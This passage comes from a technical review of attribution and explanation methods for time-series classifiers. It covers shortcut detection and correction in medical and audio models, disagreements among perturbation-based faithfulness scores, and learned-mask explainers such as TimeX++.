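The first correction is still the best evidence here that a map can help someone improve a time series model. The map showed where the model depended on speed, the expert recognised the dependence, and the corrected model did better on data where speed no longer revealed the answer. But the maps did not reveal the whole problem at once, and even after the second correction the network was 13 points below the 95%. One possible reason is that the four marked regions cover about a quarter of the series and may also contain real signs of a defect. Another is that speed may leave traces elsewhere, since slow strokes produced longer recordings and the researchers resampled all recordings to the same length.

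### Training against the map

To make the network disregard a region, Kraus and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. The expert's feedback is a mask $a(x)$, which is 1 at each marked time step and 0 elsewhere. If $e_t(x)$ is the attribution of time step $t$, the full loss for $D$ training series is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\big(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\big)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to ordinary errors. A score of 0.3 inside a marked region adds $0.09\lambda/D$ to the loss, while a score outside adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the network towards low scores in the marked regions. For shortcuts that extend over the whole series, Kraus and colleagues apply the same penalty to the Fourier transform of the map.

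They also tested the method with planted shortcuts. In a dataset of sleep recordings, they replaced a stretch of each training series with a wave that differed between classes, and added a faint wave whose frequency depended on the class to the whole series. The test data had neither wave. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Correction | Training data | Test data |
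|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| Local wave only | 94% | 24% |
| Faint wave only | 100% | 4% |
| Both | 47% | 48% |
| No shortcuts in the data | 68% | 62% |

Correcting one shortcut did not stop the network from using the other. An engineer who saw only the local wave on a map and trained the network to ignore it would have had a much cleaner map, but the network would have been right 24% of the time. The engineer would not have noticed the problem from the accuracy on the training data, which was high because that data contained the remaining shortcut.

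These tests with planted shortcuts are stronger evidence that the repair works than that attribution maps reveal shortcuts. The researchers generated the masks from the known positions and frequencies of the shortcuts, so nobody had to find the shortcuts on a map. With masks for only 5% of the series, the sleep network recovered from 10% to 53% when the local wave was the only shortcut, almost as much as with masks for all of them. Kraus and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on validation data without the shortcuts, so the repair also relied partly on clean data.

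Clean validation data can partly counter a shortcut without any attribution map. On a dataset of machine faults with a local shortcut, the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the clean validation data stopped improving. The convolutional network then reached 91%, compared with 93% with the penalty. A larger pretrained model reached only 67% with early stopping, compared with 98% with the penalty.

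### Whether a lower attribution means less reliance

After such a correction, the map almost always looks better because training has lowered the scores that the map displays. The network may still be using the region.

Suppose the jolt in the heart example has a height of 1 in every recording from the cardiac centre and 0 in all others. The classifier's output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the height passes 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. The gradient with respect to the jolt is zero in every training recording, so a penalty on that gradient would have no effect, even though removing the jolt from a cardiac centre recording would lower the output by 0.8.

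Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) make this argument in general form in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. In a strongly curved network, the gradient can be very different a short distance from a training point, so they penalise the largest gradient they can find as the irrelevant part of the input varies. If the gradient never exceeds $\delta$ for changes up to size $\epsilon$, no such change can move the output by more than $\delta\epsilon$. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for large networks, so they approximate it. Their experiments used images and text.

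Integrated Gradients, which Kraus and colleagues use, would assign a score to the jolt in this example, because the path from a baseline of zero crosses the jump. But it still gives no score to a flat stretch at zero, so the penalty would not apply to a shortcut of that kind.

A network can also satisfy the penalty in a way that has little to do with the task. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports this for language models trained to match their attention weights to human annotations. The weights came to resemble the annotations, but other attribution methods gave little evidence that the models relied more on the annotated words. The paper recommends checking a corrected model with methods that its training did not target.

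But those methods may disagree. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) added a square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits, then trained a network with a penalty on its gradients there. They measured how strongly three kinds of map marked the square. The value fell from 23% to 0% for gradients, from 39% to 13% for GradCAM, and from 60% to 32% for LIME. One would conclude from the gradients that the network no longer used the square, but from LIME that it still relied on it considerably. A better test was accuracy on pictures where the square no longer gave away the label, which rose from 79% to 99%, the same as for a network that had never seen the squares.

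On pictures of clothing, by contrast, a method that rewards high scores in the right region lowered GradCAM's value for the square from 35% to 28%, but accuracy stayed at 58%, compared with 89% for a network without the shortcut. A map can therefore improve without helping the user, and it can also keep marking a shortcut that no longer does harm.

Accuracy on clean data is the better check because it depends on what the network does and not on how an attribution method summarises it. But a classifier may do well on recordings without a jolt and still report an infarction when a healthy patient's recording contains a jolt. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, therefore use two test sets, one without the artefact and one in which they insert it into recordings of every class. For heart recordings, they planted static noise in the first second of one lead,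 only for patients with thickened heart muscle.

### Coughs in happy speech

Sound recordings are a fairer test of whether attribution maps help people discover shortcuts, because an event can occur at any moment and a person can listen to whatever the map marks. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise four emotions in speech. They then added a cough at a random point in each "happy" recording and retrained the network. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

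To explain a prediction, they adapted LIME to sound. They made about 3,000 copies of the recording, silenced a different combination of tenth-of-a-second segments in each, and fitted a random forest to the network's outputs instead of LIME's linear model. The resulting scores separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an average AUC of 0.92. Because the position of the coughs varied, this result is stronger in this respect than the one for the spikes.

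Bolaños and colleagues also show a map for the network that they trained without added coughs. For the same recording, the word "great" gets the highest score, but the cough gets some weight too. They find this reasonable, because a network that has heard few coughs may react to one. If so, the score is faithful, but there is no shortcut, since coughs had no link with happiness in that network's training data. An auditor who saw only this second map might have suspected a shortcut. Comparing the two networks made the difference clear, but an auditor rarely has a second network trained on clean data.

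The follow-up, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* by Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), uses sounds that occur together naturally. The researchers selected applause clips that also contained laughter, and clips of the other classes that did not. They did the same for birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks. To decide whether a network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on clips with and without the second sound. For liquids, recall (here the average of the shares of correct answers for target clips and for all others) fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the speech. All the networks except the one for dogs had learned the shortcut.

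The researchers then kept only the highest-scoring tenth of each clip and had six audio-language models describe what remained. Another language model collected the descriptions that recurred within a class, and a description counted if at least three of the six models supported it. The resulting descriptions included the laughter, the male speech and the female speech, but the wind was described only as "continuous sound". No clock appeared in the descriptions for the dog network, which had not learned to use the clock.

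This pipeline summarises 30 maps per class in words, which are much easier to audit than 30 curves. However, some of the descriptions were wrong: the models described applause as an explosion and a small dog's yelp as sneezing. A person also still has to know that laughter is the wrong reason to report applause. Two seconds of one ECG lead would be harder to describe in words.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

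Recent studies of medical recordings have found natural shortcuts, mostly by examining how researchers collected or split the data. *CRCC* (2026) describes EEG recordings from people with depression and healthy controls at several sites, where researchers had often recorded the two groups in separate periods and settings. A simple network at one site was surprisingly accurate, which the paper attributes to this separation. The evidence came from plots of how the recordings cluster by site.

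*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) describes a shortcut created by the test procedure. Ten people viewed the same 72 pictures for 5,184 trials each, and classifiers had to tell from the EEG what kind of object a picture showed. Later studies put responses to all 72 pictures in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could recognise the response to a particular picture without learning anything general about the kind of object. The paper reports severely inflated accuracy for every model it examines and says that the problem invalidates dozens of publications.

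Emotion recognition has a similar problem. Datasets often assign one emotion to each video, so a network can predict the label by recognising the video. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) points out that testing on new people does not reveal this, because they watch the same videos. It proposes that among trials with the same emotion, the prediction should not depend on which video was playing. An attribution map would be of little use here, because the brain's response to a particular video is real brain activity, and the map might mark plausible electrodes and moments.

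For heart recordings, the most relevant natural evidence comes from *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026). The frequency spectrum of a brain or heart recording has peaks on top of a smooth background that falls towards high frequencies. This background varies with age, alertness and recording conditions. Bindra and Panwar removed the background from the test recordings, kept the phase of every frequency, and measured how much accuracy fell. As a control, they put other copies through the same transformation but restored the original spectrum.

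On PTB-XL, three networks that separate normal from abnormal heart recordings had a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. Without the background they scored between 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance. The control copies made no difference. Patients with abnormal recordings were older, averaging 65 years against 52, so the networks might have been using signs of age. But when the researchers compared patients of the same sex and similar age, removing the background still lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.3.

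The networks clearly depend on something that this change removes, but it is much less certain that this is a shortcut. The sharp QRS complex contributes to a wide range of frequencies, so flattening the spectrum also distorts the shapes that a cardiologist would use. Bindra and Panwar acknowledge that their model of the background fits heart recordings poorly. The method is more convincing for EEG, where removing the background destroyed a network's ability to tell sleep from waking but hardly affected its ability to tell two stages of sleep apart. One pretrained EEG model's performance fell to chance even on the control copies, which shows why the control is needed.

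### Experimenting on the network

Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, tested a case close to the invented example of the two hospitals. They trained networks on PTB-XL after adding a recording artefact to 98% of the infarctions and 2% of the other recordings. The artefact was a mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start, or a filter that removed fine detail. They simulated a second hospital by adding the artefact to a random half of the recordings. The artefact alone could flip 75% to 91% of the networks' infarction calls.

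The researchers asked three language models to find out what was wrong. The models could run the network 30 times, inspect its internal activity and feed it signals they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 identified all three artefacts, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified the hum and the pulse but missed the filter. Opus also edited the networks' weights so that the artefact flipped at most 2% of the calls. In a control case, where the second hospital simply had sicker patients, none of the models reported an artefact.

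These investigators found the filter, which acts on every time step and would be very hard to recognise on a heatmap. They had 500 labelled recordings in which the artefact was no longer correlated with the diagnosis. They also knew from the prompt that the network did worse at the second hospital, especially on infarctions, and that relying on anything that does not come from the heart is a defect. Each model had only one attempt per case, so the success rate is uncertain.

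### What the successful cases had in common

The attribution methods did best with shortcuts that occupied a short stretch of time, such as a spike, a phase of the press stroke or a cough. In each case someone could also tell that the marked stretch was irrelevant, because Ibarra and colleagues had planted the spike, the press expert knew the physics, and Bolaños and colleagues had clips without the second sound. A cardiologist who sees high scores on a slightly raised ST segment has no such way to tell whether an infarction or a badly chosen filter raised it.

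Comparing many maps reveals only some shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues describe a method that groups the maps of a whole dataset and looks for unusual clusters. It works on input maps only if the artefact produces high scores in similar places. Grouping the scores of the network's internal units is more flexible, and it revealed the noise that they had planted in one ECG lead. But they warn that a dominant shortcut may not look unusual. If nearly all infarctions come from the cardiac centre, the classifier normally recognises an infarction by the jolt, and the unusual maps belong to the few patients from elsewhere.

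A strong shortcut also leaves few examples without it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on images when very few examples lacked the shortcut. Methods that use explanations generally did better, but the validation data contained too few examples without the shortcut to choose settings reliably. If the cardiac centre supplied 98% of 1,000 infarctions in the heart example, only 20 would lack the jolt. A classifier that recognised 16 of them would be 80% accurate on them, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the engineers could hardly tell a successful correction from a mediocre one.

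## Why scores of explanation quality disagree

In a perturbation test, such as those Islam and Fox used, researchers alter the points that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Different versions of the test often rank the same attribution methods in different orders.

### A perturbation test on five time steps

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a series of five time steps and 0.2 for a series of zeros. The five steps add 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 to the output, and a map ranks them in that order. The analyst sets the steps to zero one by one from the top of the ranking, keeping earlier steps at zero, and records the output after each change. The analyst then restores the series and repeats the procedure from the bottom of the ranking.

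| Steps set to zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The degradation score is the average gap between the two rows after each of the $m$ removals:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - M_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the output after removing the $i$ highest-ranked steps, and $L_i$ is the output after removing the $i$ lowest-ranked ones. This map scores 0.4. A map with the reverse ranking would score −0.4, and random rankings would average 0. The map may contain false highlights if removing the top-ranked steps has no effect, and it has an omission if removing the bottom-ranked steps has a large effect.

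The example works because setting a step to zero removes exactly what that step contributed. With a real network, the altered series may be unlike anything in the training data. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) reports classifiers whose output fell from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the altered points were relevant. An analyst who looked only at the top row of such a test would think the map was excellent.

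*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier may also associate the replacement value, such as zero, with one of the classes. In the heart example, an ST segment at zero volts looks healthy. Flattening the ST segments lowers the infarction score of a sick patient's recording, but a healthy patient's recording still looks healthy. A correct map of the healthy recording would therefore get a poor score.

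In a case study, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*) show how much the replacement can matter. They tested maps of a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced the marked patches with an extreme dark value, the average output over the whole test (lower is better) was 0.355 for random maps and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the six methods, so the test hardly distinguished any method from chance. When they made the network skip the marked patches in its calculations, random maps scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The network was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

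Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose the steps of another series add +0.4, −0.4, +0.1, +0.05 and 0 to a starting value of 0.5, giving an output of 0.65. Removing the first two steps together leaves the output at 0.65, while removing the third and fourth lowers it to 0.5. A test that removes two steps at once therefore gives a better score to a map that ranks the weaker third and fourth steps highest than to one that ranks the first two highest.

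### Why the low-ranked points matter

Many tests alter only the top-ranked points. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022) showed in *Perturbation Effect* that this is misleading for time series. Their 2025 paper lists four reasons. Altering only these points does not show whether the replacement value pushed the series outside the range of the model's training data. It reveals that a map is useless only if the analyst also tests a random map. It cannot distinguish a useless map from one that ranks the points in reverse order, which would be easy to correct. Finally, an average over many series can hide the fact that a method works for only some of them.

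Šimić and colleagues use two scores to address these problems. The first is a degradation score that gives the $i$-th of $n$ gaps the weight $((n-i+1)/n)^3$, so early removals count more. The second is the share of series for which the first score is positive minus the share for which it is negative. If the first score is positive for 80 series and negative for 20, the second is 0.6. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, and set the result to 0 if the signs conflict.

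They applied this to 12 methods, including a random one, on five datasets and five types of network, with 23 ways of replacing values. As a check, they scored maps of an untrained network, which has learned nothing for a map to show. Every score was below 0.006, compared with up to 0.45 for the trained network of the same design.

No replacement worked best in every case. On one set of fetal heart recordings, two convolutional networks were both about 95% accurate, but zeros and the series mean worked best for one, while copying in neighbouring stretches worked best for the other. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. This may also limit replacements produced by generative models, since those models learn from the data alone.

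They therefore recommend using several replacements and averaging the rankings, giving more weight to replacements under which the best method scores well. In their example, when uniform noise replaces the values, occlusion ranks first and Integrated Gradients second, but the top score is only 0.049. When the series mean replaces them, Integrated Gradients ranks first with 0.451 and occlusion third. Each ranking is weighted by the square of its top score, so the second ranking counts about 84 times as much as the first, and Integrated Gradients ranks first overall.

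This procedure reduces the damage from an absurd replacement, but it is partly circular. A replacement counts as suitable because some method scores well with it, and occlusion works nearly the same way as the test. Sarpong and Commey describe a clearer case. Every method with the completeness property automatically passes a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output.

### Training the model to expect gaps

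Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) had earlier addressed the problem of unfamiliar series by training the model on similar ones. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, they replaced up to 80% of each training series with random noise, in blocks of one to seven time steps. In the test, they replaced the top-ranked points with the same kind of noise. Because the model had been trained on such noise, they attribute any fall in its output to lost information.

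An older remedy was to delete the marked points from the training data and train a new model. It was rejected because the new model may use different evidence, so its accuracy shows how much redundant information the data contains, not what evidence the original model used.

Turbé and colleagues compared six methods on three types of network and three datasets (artificial data, engine recordings and ECGs). Their main score is the area under the curve of the relative drop in the network's output as they remove the top-ranked points. Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. For a Transformer on the artificial data, it scored 0.943, compared with 0.407 for a random ranking. KernelSHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values, scored 0.362 in the same test and was below random in four of the nine combinations. A poor score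 can therefore result from the way a method estimates Shapley values rather than from the Shapley values themselves.

Even these two scores from one paper sometimes disagreed. The second score also depends on the lowest-ranked points. For the convolutional network, DeepLiftShap ranked first on all three datasets under the second score, but Shapley sampling ranked first on two of them under the main score.

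Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of a score reflects how much a point contributes to the output. If a map assigns 30% of its positive score to certain points, replacing those points should remove a corresponding part of the output. This did not hold for any of the six methods. A point with a score of 0.1 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but it does not necessarily account for 10% of an output of 1.

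Šimić and colleagues object that an analyst usually has to explain a model that is already trained, and that Turbé and colleagues used only one kind of replacement. A model trained to handle gaps may also rely less on any single wave than one trained on clean recordings. If so, Turbé and colleagues' argument against retraining applies to their own solution, unless the hospital deploys the model they trained with noise.

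### Scores that depend on the class

Baer and colleagues first noticed on four real datasets that degradation scores could be high for one class and near zero for another. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. They suggest subtracting a penalty, which for two classes is half the gap:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|$$

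If a method scored 0.6 on infarctions and 0 on healthy recordings, its average would be 0.3 and its adjusted score 0. The penalty reveals the gap but not whether the maps or the test caused it.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data so that the location of the evidence was known. Each series was 150 time steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes in a dataset had the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. This gave eight datasets, each with 1,000 training series. Two types of network classified the series with at least 90% accuracy in all but one case.

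The researchers computed maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They gave each map a degradation score and a second score for how well its high attributions coincided with the position of the pattern. The second score ranged from 0 for a random map to 1 for a perfect one.

The two scores were mostly better for opposite classes. The maps had better position scores for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but better degradation scores for class 0 in six. For occlusion maps of a ResNet on sine waves of different strengths, the position score rose from 0.31 for the weak wave to 0.68 for the strong one, while the degradation score with zeros fell from 0.56 to 0.23. The average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes, where 1 would mean they ranked the maps identically.

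These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses a perturbation score as a substitute for knowing where the evidence is. They do not prove that the perturbation score is wrong and the position score is right. The position score assumes that a good map covers the whole pattern, but a network can recognise a raised level by its edges alone. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this, and their maps of raised levels did tend to mark the edges. The study also covers only single-channel series and three general-purpose methods.

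### TIMING and the effect of changing the measure

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, ICML 2025) argues that cancellation has distorted the ranking of methods for time series. It also criticises tests that measure how far accuracy falls when the marked points are removed, because accuracy depends on the true labels. If a model relies on a spurious correlation, removing those points can make it more accurate. In the heart example, deleting the jolt from a healthy patient's recording could correct a false diagnosis, so a map that rightly marked the jolt would get a bad score.

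Their first experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and a network that predicts whether a patient will die. When they removed the 10% of points with the largest Integrated Gradients scores, ignoring signs, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that only points that raised the output came first, the figure fell to 85.5%. This was better than the 93.0% for Extrmask, a recent method that learns which points to mask. The two Integrated Gradients results used the same explanation and differed only in the order in which the researchers removed points.

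Jang and colleagues therefore remove points one at a time, in order of absolute score, and add up every movement of the output. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

where $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked points, $F$ is the list of class probabilities, and the norm adds up the absolute changes in them. In the example with steps of +0.4 and −0.4, the output moves from 0.65 to 0.25 and back to 0.65. For this one output, the movements add up to 0.8, while removing the two weak steps gives only 0.15. The companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), applies the same sum to the lowest-ranked points and should be small.

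The new measure changes the ranking drastically. The table shows eight of the 14 methods compared on MIMIC-III. The middle columns come from removing the top 20% of points at once. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | CPD, first 50 points (higher is better) |
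|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| DeepLIFT | 97.4% | 0.00 | 0.142 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.44 | 0.366 |
| Gradient SHAP | 97.5% | 0.57 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 98.8% | −0.26 | 0.071 |
| Occlusion | 99.1% | −0.26 | 0.016 |

ContraLSP, another method that learns a mask, ranks best of the 14 methods by the first measure and worst by CPD. Jang and colleagues explain that such methods tend to give a score of zero to points that lower the output, which hides evidence against the prediction. Removing these supposedly unimportant points can change the output considerably.

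TIMING is their own modification of Integrated Gradients. The ordinary method with a zero baseline scales the whole series up from zero, so the shape never changes and the method never observes what happens when one part loses its usual relation to the rest. The scaled-down series may also be unlike the training data. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their recorded values and scales only the remaining points:

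$$R_{t,i} = x_{t,i}\,\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(\alpha\, M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{t,i} = 1\right]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the points that the method scales and 0 for those it keeps, $\odot$ multiplies point by point, and $F_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class. The formula averages over many masks, but drawing a new mask at each point of the path is enough in practice, so an explanation takes about 0.04 seconds. However, TIMING loses completeness.

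TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets in the comparison. Its gain over Integrated Gradients was large on the boiler data, where CPD rose from 0.752 to 1.578 with zeros as replacement values. The gain was small on MIMIC-III, where CPD rose from 0.342 to 0.366 with zeros and from 0.172 to 0.177 with averages, and the standard errors were 0.021 and 0.011.

CPD solves the problem of cancellation but not the others. It still depends on a replacement value, and a network that reacts erratically to unnatural series can produce a high total for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. Jang and colleagues also warn that arranging points so that positive and negative ones alternate can inflate CPD. On an artificial dataset with known evidence, ContraLSP recovered far more of the relevant points than TIMING did (a recall measure of 0.85 against 0.43), but its CPD was lower (0.158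 against 0.208). Jang and colleagues reply that the network may not use the points the designers had in mind. That is true, but they could have tested this by altering those points directly.

### Maps that change when the window moves

One can also test a map without removing anything. Analysts usually cut a long recording into overlapping windows and compute a map for each. If the same beat appears in two windows, its time steps should rank in roughly the same order of importance in both. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested this on five datasets. They simulated the moving window by placing each series at the start, middle or end of a longer frame and filling the rest of the frame and three extra channels with noise.

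Kendall's tau between two rankings is 1 if every pair of points is in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For Integrated Gradients, the average tau was between 0.05 and 0.19 for a temporal convolutional network and between 0.03 and 0.32 for a Transformer. An analyst could therefore get a substantially different ranking for the same heartbeat after moving the window.

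The LSTM's values were much higher, from 0.77 to 0.95, but only because its maps favoured the last time steps regardless of where the real series was, so consistent maps are not necessarily informative.

Low values are also weaker evidence of a faulty map than they appear. Moving the series changes its surroundings, so the network may really process it differently. Many neighbouring time steps have nearly equal scores, so small changes can reorder them without visibly altering the map. In another test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the informative channel with a noisy one and found that the rankings often changed. But they trained a separate network for each arrangement, and the two networks may have learned to use different points.

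### What a claim of faithfulness covers

Some of these disagreements would remain even if every test worked perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight common criteria and conclude that they test different claims about the model. Some test whether the scores predict how much the output will change. Others test whether the output depends on the marked points, or whether the marked points alone are enough to support it.

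In the earlier example, either of two identical spikes is enough for the full output. If the map marks only the first, it passes a test of whether the marked points are enough, because keeping that spike alone preserves the full output. But removing the spike changes nothing, so the map fails a test of whether the output depends on the marked points. Both results are correct, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of criterion.

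A published claim that a method is faithful therefore holds for the criterion, replacement value, network and data in the test. It also usually holds only on average. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that an attribution method clearly beat random rankings over 30 randomly chosen sales series, but the standard deviation of its advantage across series was about as large as the average advantage. If the advantages were normally distributed, the method would do no better than random on roughly one series in six.

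Researchers who use these tests can reply, with good evidence, that several imperfect tests together still rule out bad methods. The scores of Šimić and colleagues were close to zero for random maps and for an untrained network. *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the most important past values in four forecasting datasets with the channel's average and checked whether the forecast changed enough. Random rankings passed for 7% to 17% of the forecast horizons, Integrated Gradients for 49% to 84%, and TimeSHAP, a Shapley-value method, for 44% to 99%. Integrated Gradients and TimeSHAP each scored higher on two datasets, so the test did not settle which is better, but both did far better than random rankings. Attention weights did worse than random rankings on two of the four datasets.

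The reply is sound when the tests have different weaknesses and a method does no better than random on any of them. Adding more tests is not enough. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* combines four replacement strategies with a committee of independently trained classifiers, and measures how much accuracy the committee loses when the marked points change. This guards against the quirks of a single classifier, but it can't show what the classifier being examined uses. If that classifier relied on the jolt and the committee did not, a faithful map would get a low score.

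Ruling out a method in general is also risky. Occlusion was often slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients in the first study by Baer and colleagues, but CPD ranked it third from last on the intensive-care data. For patterns that extend over the whole series, all these tests can give a correct map a poor score. If a wave runs through 100 time steps and each step contributes equally to the output, the two curves coincide however the steps are ranked. The degradation score is then zero for every method, even one that scores each step correctly.

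## Whether newer explanation methods repair the faults

Temporal saliency rescaling and TIMING adjust existing ways of computing a map, and frequency-domain attribution applies them to frequency components instead of time steps. Other researchers make larger changes to the procedure by training a second network to choose the important points, replacing a removed stretch with a realistic one, or explaining the output with learned patterns. Researchers can also give up post-hoc explanation and build a classifier whose output is a sum of readable parts.

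### Training a network to choose the points

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients compute the explanation for each recording from scratch. The learned mask method uses a network called the selector, which is trained on many recordings to give each point a probability of being kept. The selector can then explain a new recording in a single pass. A good mask keeps little of the series but preserves the classifier's prediction.

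The information bottleneck expresses this trade-off mathematically. If $X$ is the series, $Y$ the label and $X'$ the part that the mask keeps, the selector should maximise

$$I(Y;X') - \alpha\, I(X;X')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a selection that reveals the label, and the second penalises one that retains more of the series than necessary. The size of that penalty is set by $\alpha$.

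A selector can satisfy this formula with a useless map. *TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every time step is randomly +1 or −1, and the label is 1 if one particular step, say the 50th, is +1. The right explanation is the 50th step. But a selector could check the 50th step and then keep a −1 from anywhere in the series when the label is 1, and a +1 when the label is 0. The kept value always reveals the label, so the selection looks sufficient, but the map marks an arbitrary step whose value has the opposite sign to the real evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate that this selection is an optimal solution of the formula for long series.

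The shape of the mask can also encode the class. In the heart example, a selector could keep a flat stretch near the start of the recording for every infarction and a flat stretch near the end for every healthy patient. A second network trained to predict the label from these selections would soon be right every time, even if the flat stretches contained no sign of an infarction. The map would then have both an omission and a false highlight, yet score perfectly for sufficiency.

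Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that explanations can encode predictions in this way when a method trains the selector and the predictor together. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor that approximates the true distribution of the label given any subset of the input. This predictor has not learned to infer the label from which inputs the selector chooses. Given only the uninformative flat stretches, it could do no better than chance, which would expose the leak. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains the selector with the same kind of predictor.

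TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the unselected points with random noise. It then trains a copy of the classifier to give the same output for the noise-filled series as the original classifier gives for the complete series. Liu and colleagues object that the choice of points can encode the output, which the copy can learn to decode, and that making the copy requires access to the classifier's internals.

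Their own method, TimeX++, uses the original classifier, which has had no chance to learn a code. But that classifier has never seen series full of noise either, so a further network, the conditioner, turns each masked series into a more realistic one. The selector and the conditioner train together to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{LC}} + \alpha L_M + \beta\,(L_{\text{KL}} + L_{dr})$$

The first term measures how much the classifier's output differs between the new series and the original. $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the new series similar to real data, and $L_{dr}$ keeps it close to a version of the original in which noise replaces the unselected points.

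$L_M$ limits the mask. For a point that the selector keeps with probability $\pi$, its main part is

$$\pi \log\frac{\pi}{0.5} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{0.5}$$

The penalty is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 0.37 for 0.9 and 0.69 for 1. The selector therefore leaves a point's probability at 0.5 unless keeping the point helps to preserve the prediction. The penalty is as large for a probability of 0 as for 1, so it does not by itself make maps short. A second part of $L_M$ penalises differences between neighbouring time steps, which favours continuous stretches.

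TimeX++ prevents one kind of leak but only partly prevents another. The conditioner receives the whole original series as well as the mask, so it could copy the real evidence into the new series even where the mask leaves it out. The classifier would then give the right output regardless of the mask. Only $L_{dr}$ discourages this, by pulling the unselected points towards noise. When Liu and colleagues removed that term, their maps' score on heart recordings fell from 0.660 to 0.152, as one would expect if the conditioner no longer needed the mask.

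That score is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map ranks every relevant point above all others. On the same recordings, TimeX scored 0.472 and Integrated Gradients 0.418. The improvement is large, but the "relevant points" were the QRS complexes, where a cardiologist would look for these arrhythmias, so a high score may mean only that the maps are plausible.

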